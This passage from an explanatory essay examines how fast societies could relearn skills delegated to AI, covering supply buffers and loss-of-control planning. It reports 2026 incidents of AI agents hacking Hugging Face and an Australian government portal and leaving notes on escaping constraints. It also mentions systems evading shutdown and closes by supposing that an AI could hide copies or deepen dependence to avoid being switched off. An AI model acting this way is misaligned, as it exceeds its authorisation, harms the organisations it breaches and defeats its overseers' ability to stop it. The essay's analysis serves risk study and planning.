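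*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) looks at the same problem from an employer's side. Involving workers lowers output today but preserves their ability to take over when AI fails. A firm may involve them most when the AI is moderately reliable, because a system that never fails needs no backup and one that fails often is hardly worth using. By contrast, Park, Kim and Han's simulations had no employer deciding how much practice was worth paying for, and in them more failures always meant more skill. Shutting the AI off in a quarter of the time steps raised final skill from 0.127 to 0.346.

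### Collapse of shared knowledge

The best-known threshold model concerns a society's collective knowledge. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that people's own efforts to learn add to a common stock of general knowledge. If AI advice is accurate enough, and people respond by making much less effort, that stock can eventually vanish even though each person still gets good advice. But they do not treat the decline as final. According to a summary from MIT, their preferred policy would start with a moratorium on AI agents, to rebuild public knowledge above the tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy.

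*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out that the threshold result depends on how strongly people cut their effort, which nobody has measured. It also disputes the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge, and considers the proposed remedy politically unrealistic. It accepts that the danger is credible, citing a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, but concludes that catastrophe is not guaranteed.

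In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model assumes identical generations that never overlap. She argues that adding older people who live alongside the young would change the results about stability. The objection matters for relearning because such a model leaves out surviving experts. It would matter less if the older generation had also stopped doing the work.

### Data that could settle the question

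Huang and Vishnoi describe how to look for lock-in while AI is still available. Researchers would record which tasks each person delegates, set occasional tasks without AI to measure skill, and score the AI working alone. They could use these records to estimate the boundary between the two end states and check whether people on opposite sides of it diverge.

Suppose researchers took AI away from two groups, one that had kept about half its skill and one that had kept 5%, and tested both every few weeks. Under Caosun and Aral's equation, the weaker group would at first improve almost twice as fast as the other. Under the model in *The enrichment paradox*, it would improve less than a quarter as fast. The first few tests could therefore show which assumption about learning is closer to the truth.

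Distinguishing slow recovery from no recovery would take longer. If the stronger group needed six months to reach 0.8, the equation in *The enrichment paradox* implies that the weaker group should reach 0.5 after about a year. If the weaker group's scores were still flat after two or three years of regular practice, even the slowest of these learning curves would overestimate its recovery. Giving half of each group a teacher would show whether people had lacked time or someone to learn from.

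## What if every sector delegates to AI at the same time?

Most of the people who recovered a lost skill, or learned an unfamiliar one in a hurry, had someone to learn from or buy tools from. The table lists the intact sector that helped in seven of the cases described so far.

| Recovery | Intact sector | Why it still had the skill or tools |
|---|---|---|
| American war production | Machine-tool makers and working factories | Peacetime industry had kept them busy |
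| Celestial navigation in the US Navy | The Merchant Marine Academy | It had never stopped teaching the subject |
| Britain's *Astute* submarines | The American shipbuilder Electric Boat | The United States had never completely stopped building submarines |
| Fixed-asset accounting in Finland | The software supplier's consultants | The task was part of their business |
| Ploughing with oxen in Cuba | Older farmers and tobacco growers | Tobacco growers had always used oxen |
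| Kayaks in northwest Greenland | Inuit from Baffin Island | They lived far away and had not shared the loss |
| Ocean voyaging in Hawaii | Navigators on Satawal | They still had to fish at sea for food |

The losses in the table had narrow causes. Tractors replaced oxen but did not affect navigators, and an accounting program did not affect submarine designers. AI that can do most kinds of mental work could affect all these groups at once. If the Finnish accountants had relied on such a system, the consultants who rescued them and the people who taught the chamber of commerce's courses might have relied on it too.

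### The case that no intact sector would be left

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI differs from earlier machines because it could replace human thinking in almost every role. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones. Someone with a calculator, for example, still has to know what to calculate. If AI takes over the more complex tasks too, people who lose one kind of mental work may have no other kind to move to.

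Competition would then spread the change. A company that insisted on close human supervision would be slower and more expensive than its rivals, and a country that limited AI might fall behind economically and militarily.

Skills could disappear even before AI is good enough to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who expects AI to do most legal research within five years has less reason to study it now, and a law firm has less reason to train her. Employment among young Americans has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, which would fit this account, though the cause is unsettled.

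Kulveit and colleagues argue that troubled sectors can influence the healthy ones that might otherwise rescue them. Governments now regulate markets, for example, but a company that profits from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising. A rescue can also move the problem elsewhere. A government that taxed AI companies to support people without work would depend less on those people's taxes, and so would have less reason to listen to them.

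The paper is about people's influence over society, and it does not estimate how long relearning a skill would take. But the incentives it describes would also remove teachers, so if the paper is right about those incentives, every profession could run short of experts in the same period.

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes the crisis that might follow. People fix the small failures of automated systems, so a medium-sized failure may never occur to warn them. Meanwhile they come to depend on the systems so much that society could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems fail together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might disrupt a few systems, whose failures would put others into conditions they were not trained for, causing those to fail too. Christiano expects some AI systems to be seeking influence for themselves by then,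 which would make the crisis worse, but the failures could spread without that. He thinks people could withstand the crisis only after a large and possibly very expensive effort to reduce their dependence on machines.

Christiano doesn't say when this point would come or how to locate it, and he concedes that any precise account of a catastrophe is unlikely to come true. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that institutions sharing the same AI models could fail together. They add that each step from a local failure to a permanent loss needs its own evidence, and that delegation is not permanent as long as people have the authority to change it and something to replace it with.

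### Would people stop it in time?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), rough notes on a paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond with AI's help. People would also still own most of the capital and receive its income, even if they no longer earned wages. Political leaders and company heads could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. The notes give a rough guess that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as either a few people seizing most of it or badly behaved AI causing a catastrophe.

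These points about power are reasonable, but they give little reassurance about the loss of skill. The notes accept that people would do almost none of the work or decision-making, and welcome this if the AI is trustworthy. Owning shares in a hospital run by AI doesn't enable someone to treat its patients if the AI stops. The proposed response also relies on AI's help, which people might not have if they were forced to take the work back.

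In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios include the processes that speed up the handover to AI but leave out those that would slow it, such as protest, political conflict and personal dislike of the technology. Countries would also adopt AI at different speeds. If one country kept AI out of medical diagnosis and its neighbour did not, the first would keep skills that the second could relearn from, whatever its reasons for keeping AI out.

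That criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss regulation and cultural resistance but expect competition to weaken both. The disagreement is over how strong the resistance would be, and Jedlička's historical comparisons don't settle it because they are meant mainly as illustrations.

Governments could require professions to keep some people working without AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, notes that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), however, predicts that officials will keep their formal authority but lose the expertise to challenge the AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that institutions can protect a weak party by ensuring that a strong one would suffer losses in a conflict, but only while those losses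 stay large relative to what the strong party can produce. These papers suggest that a practice requirement would be easier to introduce while regulators can still tell whether people are meeting it, though none of this is evidence about a real government.

### Recovery in parallel and in sequence

When countries or sectors all give up a skill for the same reason, it is much less likely that one of them will still have the skill and be able to help the others. Suppose ten countries each have a 70% chance of giving up a skill. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten give it up is 0.7^10, or about 3%. If they all respond to the same prices and rivals, and so make the same choice, the chance is 70%. Each country has a 30% chance of keeping the skill in both cases, but when they all make the same choice, a country that loses the skill can't relearn it from any of the others.

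Losing AI everywhere at once also affects how long recovery takes. Suppose that power companies need 6 months to work properly without AI, equipment manufacturers need 12, and hospitals need 18. If none of them needs anything from the others, they can all recover in parallel, and the slowest sets the total:

time in parallel = max(6, 12, 18) = 18 months

If the manufacturers cannot begin until they have reliable power, and the hospitals cannot begin until they have new equipment, the times add up:

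time in sequence = 6 + 12 + 18 = 36 months

Most real cases would fall between these figures, because people can do some retraining while they wait. Suppose each sector can complete half of its recovery without the others. The power companies finish in month 6, when the manufacturers are halfway through their own recovery, and the manufacturers finish in month 12. The hospitals complete their first half in month 9, wait until month 12 for equipment, and finish in month 21. Being able to do half the work alone removes 15 of the 18 extra months.

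The estimate could also be too low. Sectors that do not need each other's output may still compete for the same teachers or tools, as American factories competed for machine tools before Pearl Harbor. If power companies need spare parts from manufacturers, and the manufacturers need power to make them, neither can finish first unless they have stocks or some way of running at reduced output.

### Restarting a dead power grid

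Power engineers already plan for a circular dependency of this kind, because many power stations need electricity to start. Their controls, cooling and fuel-handling equipment must be running before the generators can produce anything. That electricity normally comes from the grid, so it is unavailable if the whole grid has failed.

The solution is called *black start*. It relies on a few stations that can start without power from the grid and keep running while disconnected from it, according to a definition quoted by Power Magazine. The US Department of Energy (2019) sets out the steps:

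1. A small power source at the station supplies its controls, cooling and other start-up equipment.
2. Operators start the turbine and bring the station's generators into operation.
3. The station sends power into its transformers and the nearest transmission lines.
4. Grid operators connect those lines into a "cranking path" to a station that cannot start by itself.
5. That station starts and supplies power for starting others.

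Spain and Portugal had to restart their grid after it collapsed on 28 April 2025. Many interacting factors caused the collapse, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Balkan Green Energy News' *Blackout in Spain, Portugal started with 2,200 MW power production loss* reports that hydropower stations began the restart. Some early attempts failed and several lines repeatedly disconnected, but by 15:30 operators had eight "islands" of working grid in Spain, according to Power Peak Digest. They finished restoring Portugal's transmission grid at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at 4:00, just over 15 hours after they began. By 7:00 they were meeting 99.95% of Spanish demand, according to the grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025).

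Stations within each island had to start one after another, but the islands could grow at the same time. Spain could also reconnect its islands to the European grid, most of which was still running.

A society that lost AI could recover in a similar way. If a few sectors could start on their own, they could then help the others, so not every sector would need to keep working without AI. A hospital whose staff still practised diagnosis without AI could train doctors from nearby hospitals. A trustworthy older model, stored offline, might also serve as a starting point.

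Relearning skills would take longer than this analogy implies. The Spanish and Portuguese operators had not lost their skills, and most of their equipment was undamaged. A power station can produce electricity soon after it starts, but a trainee may need years of learning before she can teach others.

Black start is a better guide to the preparation needed. FERC (2017), the American energy regulator, and its partners studied what would happen if operators also lost the software they use to monitor and control the grid remotely. A recovery plan can depend on the technology that has failed. FERC has also examined tests of whether a station, once started, can power the equipment needed for the next steps. According to Digital Substation, a trade website, the lessons of the Iberian blackout include mandatory black-start tests every three years, or after significant changes to a station's voltage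 controls or protection systems.

### How far has delegation gone?

Only about 22% of American firms were using AI in July 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier, according to Census Bureau figures discussed in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). The Census Bureau asks firms about recent use, so a firm can count as a user without relying on AI for anything important. The figure is also a share of firms rather than workers.

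Large companies have gone further. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, compared with 27% a year earlier. Scaling up can mean expanding their use in just one part of the business. Only 37% of the organisations surveyed reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as the year before.

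Adoption is especially high in finance. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) cites a 2024 British survey in which about three-quarters of financial firms already used AI. Most uses involved some automated decision-making, but few were fully autonomous. Shelby also warns that firms relying on the same few AI suppliers share a weakness that none of them can see from its own records. They could therefore all lose AI at once, even if each had taken reasonable care.

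Programming at AI companies is probably the closest thing to delegation by a whole profession. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI wrote more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The two figures are hard to compare because they come from different years and the companies may count code differently. Neither figure measures how well the engineers could program without AI.

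The evidence that people across sectors have lost skills is much weaker than the evidence that they use AI. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research from fields including healthcare, journalism, education and defence. It identifies the erosion of people's abilities as a risk common to these fields, but does not measure how much ability anyone has lost.

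### Use is not dependence

Sceptics can accept all these figures and still expect some sectors to keep their skills intact. An accountant who uses AI to check her calculations can still do them herself. Many of the firms in the Census figures have probably not handed any authority or responsibility to AI.

Adoption also varies between trades. People still fit pipes, repair power lines and lift patients. In a crisis, these workers could keep essential services running at reduced output and give other sectors more time to relearn skills such as accounting, but they could not teach those skills.

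Differences between countries are more useful for that purpose. If British radiologists had stopped reading scans unaided but Indian radiologists had not, Britain could hire Indian teachers. But low AI use does not always mean that a country has kept a skill. A country with hardly any radiologists may use little AI in radiology because it does little radiology, and it might adopt AI instead of training specialists.

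A country that gives up the economic benefits of AI may lose wealth and influence, but it can still keep its skills, so Kulveit and colleagues' argument about competition is weaker here than it first appears. The tiny island of Satawal, for example, supplied the navigator who taught the Hawaiians. A society that survives can supply teachers without being competitive, although a very small one would take a long time to train a modern profession.

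### Signs that an intact sector is disappearing

Existing measures mostly track people's influence rather than their skills. Kulveit and colleagues suggest recording AI's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. These would show people's influence shrinking, but people could lose influence and keep their skills, or lose their skills and keep their influence.

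*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* proposes a "dependency ratio", tested so far only in simulation:

dependency ratio = performance of the AI alone ÷ performance of the person and AI together

Suppose the AI scores 80 alone, and two workers each score 100 with its help. The ratio of the AI's score to the assisted score is 0.8 for both workers. If one would score 75 without the AI and the other 20, the ratio doesn't show that only the first would be much use without it.

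A better measure would count the people in each essential profession who have recently done the work to the normal standard without AI. Shelby applies a similar test to firms, treating people as a real fallback only if there are enough of them, they are competent and they have practised. Governments would need separate counts for each country and major employer, because one national total could hide the loss of a region's last experts.

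Such a count would become more informative as adoption approached 100%. If 90% of a profession of a million people can no longer work without AI, 100,000 still can. If the share rises to 99%, an adoption chart shows an increase of nine points, but the number who can work unaided falls to 10,000. Under the range of training assumptions used earlier, that tenfold loss would add about 3 to 33 years to the time needed to rebuild the profession.

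The most worrying pattern would be counts among the holdouts falling in every country at about the same time. If counts held steady in some countries, people could still find teachers there.

Counting individuals would miss how one sector depends on another. A hospital might pass a test without AI because its laboratory and medicine supplier were still using it. To detect this, a government could have all three work without AI on the same day. If each coped when it was the only one without AI, but they failed when all three were, an estimate of the total recovery time would have to at least partly add their separate recovery times.

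## Would relearning be fast enough in an AI loss-of-control crisis?

How much a long recovery matters depends on how much time a crisis leaves people. A *fast crisis* lasts hours to weeks, for example when AI agents attack computer systems faster than anyone can follow. A *slow crisis* builds over years, as people come to depend on AI and lose the ability to do without it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, counts both as loss of control. He calls the slow kind "slow capture" and includes the decline of human competence in it.

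In a slow crisis, people have time to relearn, and the main danger is that they fail to notice they are losing skills or put off doing anything about it. A fast crisis leaves no time to train anyone in a complex skill. The worst case is a sudden failure in a society that has already spent years losing its skills.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. A Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, dates the attack to 11–13 July. OpenAI's staff found clues in their logs on the weekend of 18–19 July, and the two companies first spoke about the attack around 20 July. By then Hugging Face had contained the attack and called the FBI. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

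The agents worked much faster than the people overseeing them. *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the agents did in hours what would take a human hacker weeks. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breakout.

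OpenAI took even longer to discover an earlier incident. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI found out only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review its earlier tests. Documents tabled in parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August and emailed the agency responsible on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

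The government's own systems had not detected the breach either, and the prime minister said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response.

Neither incident came close to a society losing control of AI. No essential service stopped, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The incidents are only limited evidence of slow detection, because people would notice a power cut or a card payment failure at once, although they might take days to work out that an AI system had caused it.

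The table sets these incidents beside recovery times from earlier cases.

| Time | Incident of 2026 | Recovery or relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 hours | | Lapsed commercial pilots regain proficiency |
| Up to 6 hours | | Ukrainian distributors restore power by hand |
| 3 days | Agents attack Hugging Face | |
| 1 week | | Most of Hydro's extrusion business returns to 70–80% of normal output |
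| About 9 days | OpenAI traces the attack to its agents | |
| 12 weeks | Australia's government hears of the Medicare breach | |
| 9 months | | The US Navy turns a beginner into a radio technician |
| 2 years | | Finnish accountants make clear progress without their software |
| 3 years | | Nainoa Thompson learns to navigate to Tahiti |
| 3¼ years | | The US Army regains a counterinsurgency doctrine |
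| Nearly 10 years | | The FAA replaces its dismissed controllers |
| About 10 years | | Cuba's food supply per person returns to its old level |
| Over 16 years | | EDF completes Flamanville 3 |

In the recoveries that took a week or less, people still had most of the skill. Recoveries that required new people or new routines took months or years. The longest ones also include delays from construction, politics and shortages of money, so they overstate how long the learning took. But even the nine-month radio course was about ninety times as long as the attack on Hugging Face.

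### What emergency planners propose

Most published plans for an AI emergency focus on detecting and stopping it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends shared criteria for recognising an incident, rehearsed procedures for escalating it, and containment measures that developers can use quickly. It found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

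The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed a warning system. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, list seven signs to monitor, including deception and attempts to avoid shutdown, and define warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain. They expect loss of control to emerge gradually, which would give people more time to prepare. They leave concrete measures for reducing the risk to later publications.

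In October 2026 three American government agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says the practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents, although companies that use agents can apply them too. AI companies are also rehearsing for a disaster, and Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* says one focus of their exercises is how to educate Congress afterwards.

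Gruetzemacher pays more attention to what happens to everyone else. His response has two stages, containment and "threat neutralization", followed by recovery. Containment stops the incident by cutting off what the AI needs to operate, and he divides it into three classes:

- Class 0 affects at most a single data centre.
- Class 1 shuts down or restricts networks and computing more widely.
- Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as power and production, and could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

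Neutralization ensures that the AI cannot resume once people restore these systems. To make containment survivable, he urges governments to strengthen supplies of food, medicine and power, but he leaves a fuller discussion to future work. He does not say who would take over AI's work or how they would learn it. A hospital would have to write its own plan for diagnosing patients without AI.

### Containment first, relearning afterwards

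The sceptics' best reply is that nobody needs to relearn accounting or radiology during the attack. Specialists contain it, as Hugging Face did before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Everyone else has to cope with the aftermath, so relearning is fast enough if stocks and degraded operation last until people can do the essential work again.

This is largely right, and it makes the problem easier in another way. Society can also recover by getting its AI back, so:

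buffer time needed = the shorter of (time until AI is safe to use again) and (time until people can do the essential work)

If specialists make AI safe again in three weeks, a hospital needs to cope for only three weeks, even if its staff would need two years to relearn everything they had delegated. Relearning becomes decisive when AI stays off longer than the buffers last. Keeping essential work going is also a lower standard than providing normal service. Ukraine's electricity distributors, for example, restored power long before their control centres worked properly.

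However, the reply assumes that containment works. According to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, experts have questioned whether anyone could turn off all AI systems. Many models are free to download, so copies exist on machines that no company or government controls. Gruetzemacher also thinks neutralization could be very difficult if the AI were working against it. He says the surest method would be to leave networks disconnected indefinitely or replace them, but he doubts that governments would choose it. If they did, people would have to relearn the work.

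The formula is also hard to use because nobody would know at the start how long AI would be off. Organisations that expect their systems back soon have little reason to retrain anyone, as the outages showed. If AI then stayed off for a year, they would have wasted the first months, when they could have been retraining people.

### How long supplies would last

Suppose the supply of some essential good drops by 60% and then recovers steadily over *T* years. The shortfall starts at 60%, ends at zero and averages 30%, so the total loss is:

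0.3 × T years of normal supply

A six-month recovery results in a total shortfall of 0.15 years' supply, or about eight weeks' worth, and a five-year recovery in one of 1.5 years' supply. To avoid any shortage, a country would need to hold that much in stock.

The International Energy Agency requires its oil-importing members to hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Switzerland requires companies to keep about three to four months of staple foods in reserve. Other official figures cover only a few days. The European Commission advised households in 2025 to keep enough supplies for at least 72 hours. The same year the Dutch central bank suggested keeping €70 in cash per adult and €30 per child, enough for about three days of essential spending if electronic payments fail. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, asks them to plan for up to 96 hours without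 outside help but does not require them to stockpile that much.

The last column of the table divides each figure by 0.3.

| Need | Buffer | Longest recovery it would cover after a 60% drop |
|---|---|---|
| Oil imports | 90 days | 300 days |
| Staple foods (Switzerland) | 3–4 months | 10–13 months |
| Household supplies (EU advice) | 3 days | 10 days |
| Hospital supplies (US planning standard) | 4 days | 13 days |
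| Cash for essentials (Dutch advice) | 3 days | 10 days |

The 60% drop is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how much a country's output would fall without AI. On these figures, the larger reserves would cover a recovery of about a year, while the smaller ones would run out in under two weeks. The Finnish accountants needed more than a year to relearn one task.

Rationing would greatly reduce the reserve needed. If people could manage on 70% of normal supply, supply would fall short only during the first half of the recovery, and the stock needed would fall from 0.3T to 0.075T. A 90-day reserve would then cover a recovery of more than three years. Cubans lived on less food than that in 1993, but tens of thousands developed a nerve disease.

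Stocks help only if people can use them. A warehouse full of grain is of little use if the company's staff no longer know how to plan deliveries without AI. Diagnoses and operations can't be stored, so a hospital's buffer time depends mostly on how much care its staff can provide without AI. The official figures cover supplies but not skill, so they probably overstate how long a heavily automated service could last.

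### The cost of switching off

Relearning time can also affect the acute stage of a crisis, because leaders have to decide whether to switch AI off while still unsure how dangerous it is. If 60% of a country's output depended on AI, a shutdown would lose it 0.15 years of output if recovery took six months, and 1.5 years of output if recovery took five years. Even in a severe recession, a country usually loses a few per cent of a year's output.

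Gruetzemacher suggests that the threshold for each class of containment should be roughly proportional to the damage the containment would do. Under that rule, leaders who expected recovery to take five years rather than six months would wait until the incident was about ten times as harmful before containing it. That would give an AI system that was getting out of control more time to spread.

The same is true if leaders weigh probabilities. Suppose they believe a rogue AI would cost the equivalent of 20 years of output if left running and a shutdown would certainly stop it. With a six-month recovery, switching AI off is worthwhile if the chance that it has gone rogue is above 0.15 ÷ 20, or 0.75%. With a five-year recovery, the chance must be above 7.5%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national priority. In this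 example, leaders facing a 5% risk would switch AI off if the country could recover in six months and leave it on if recovery took five years.

Real leaders would also care about deaths, which a calculation based on output leaves out, and a shutdown might fail. They would have reasons to hesitate that are unrelated to skill, too. Ya Libnan notes that building AI data centres now supports much of the economy, so slowing construction could do serious damage even if everyone could work without AI.

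A country can reduce the total output lost in a shutdown by recovering faster or by limiting the initial drop. Halving the initial drop from 60% to 30% saves as much output as halving the recovery time. Limiting the drop may be easier, because it requires only that some people in each essential service keep doing the work without AI, whereas a faster recovery requires a way to train many people quickly.

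Chin and colleagues argue that people can keep control of the things they care about even without direct control over AI systems. A country that could feed its people and run its hospitals without AI would have that kind of control, and its leaders could more safely act on weaker evidence.

Hesitation matters less for accidents. For these, Gruetzemacher proposes automatic "circuit breakers" that need no leader's permission, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. But an automatic shutdown would give hospitals and power companies no warning, so they would rely even more on skills they already had. He considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for the largest shutdowns because a false alarm would do so much harm.

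### An AI system that exploits the delay

An AI system that was trying to avoid being switched off could take advantage of slow relearning. It would be safest when people depended on it most, so it might wait for that dependence to grow or encourage people to delegate more. It could also hide copies of itself and wait for the shutdown to end. As food and fuel ran low, leaders would face pressure to switch systems back on before specialists had finished removing the threat. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment too early essentially returns everyone to where they started.

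Conversely, he expects that if a country could clearly survive a long shutdown, its threat to switch AI off would be credible, and an AI system considering a takeover would have less reason to try. This assumes that the system makes long-term plans, understands how much people depend on AI, and can be deterred.

Some evidence supports parts of this picture. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe AI systems that have got around shutdown mechanisms to finish a task. Reuters' sources said that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints, though Reuters could not link the notes to the attack on Hugging Face. But finishing a task is a much more limited aim than holding on to power, and the agent that reached the Medicare files was looking for spending statistics. There seems to be no published case of an AI system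 trying to make people less skilled in order to protect itself.

That part of the argument is therefore highly speculative. The pressure to switch systems back on too early is more plausible, because it doesn't require the AI to have a plan. Hungry people and failing hospitals would be enough to create it, whether the crisis began with a hostile AI, a hacker or a software fault.
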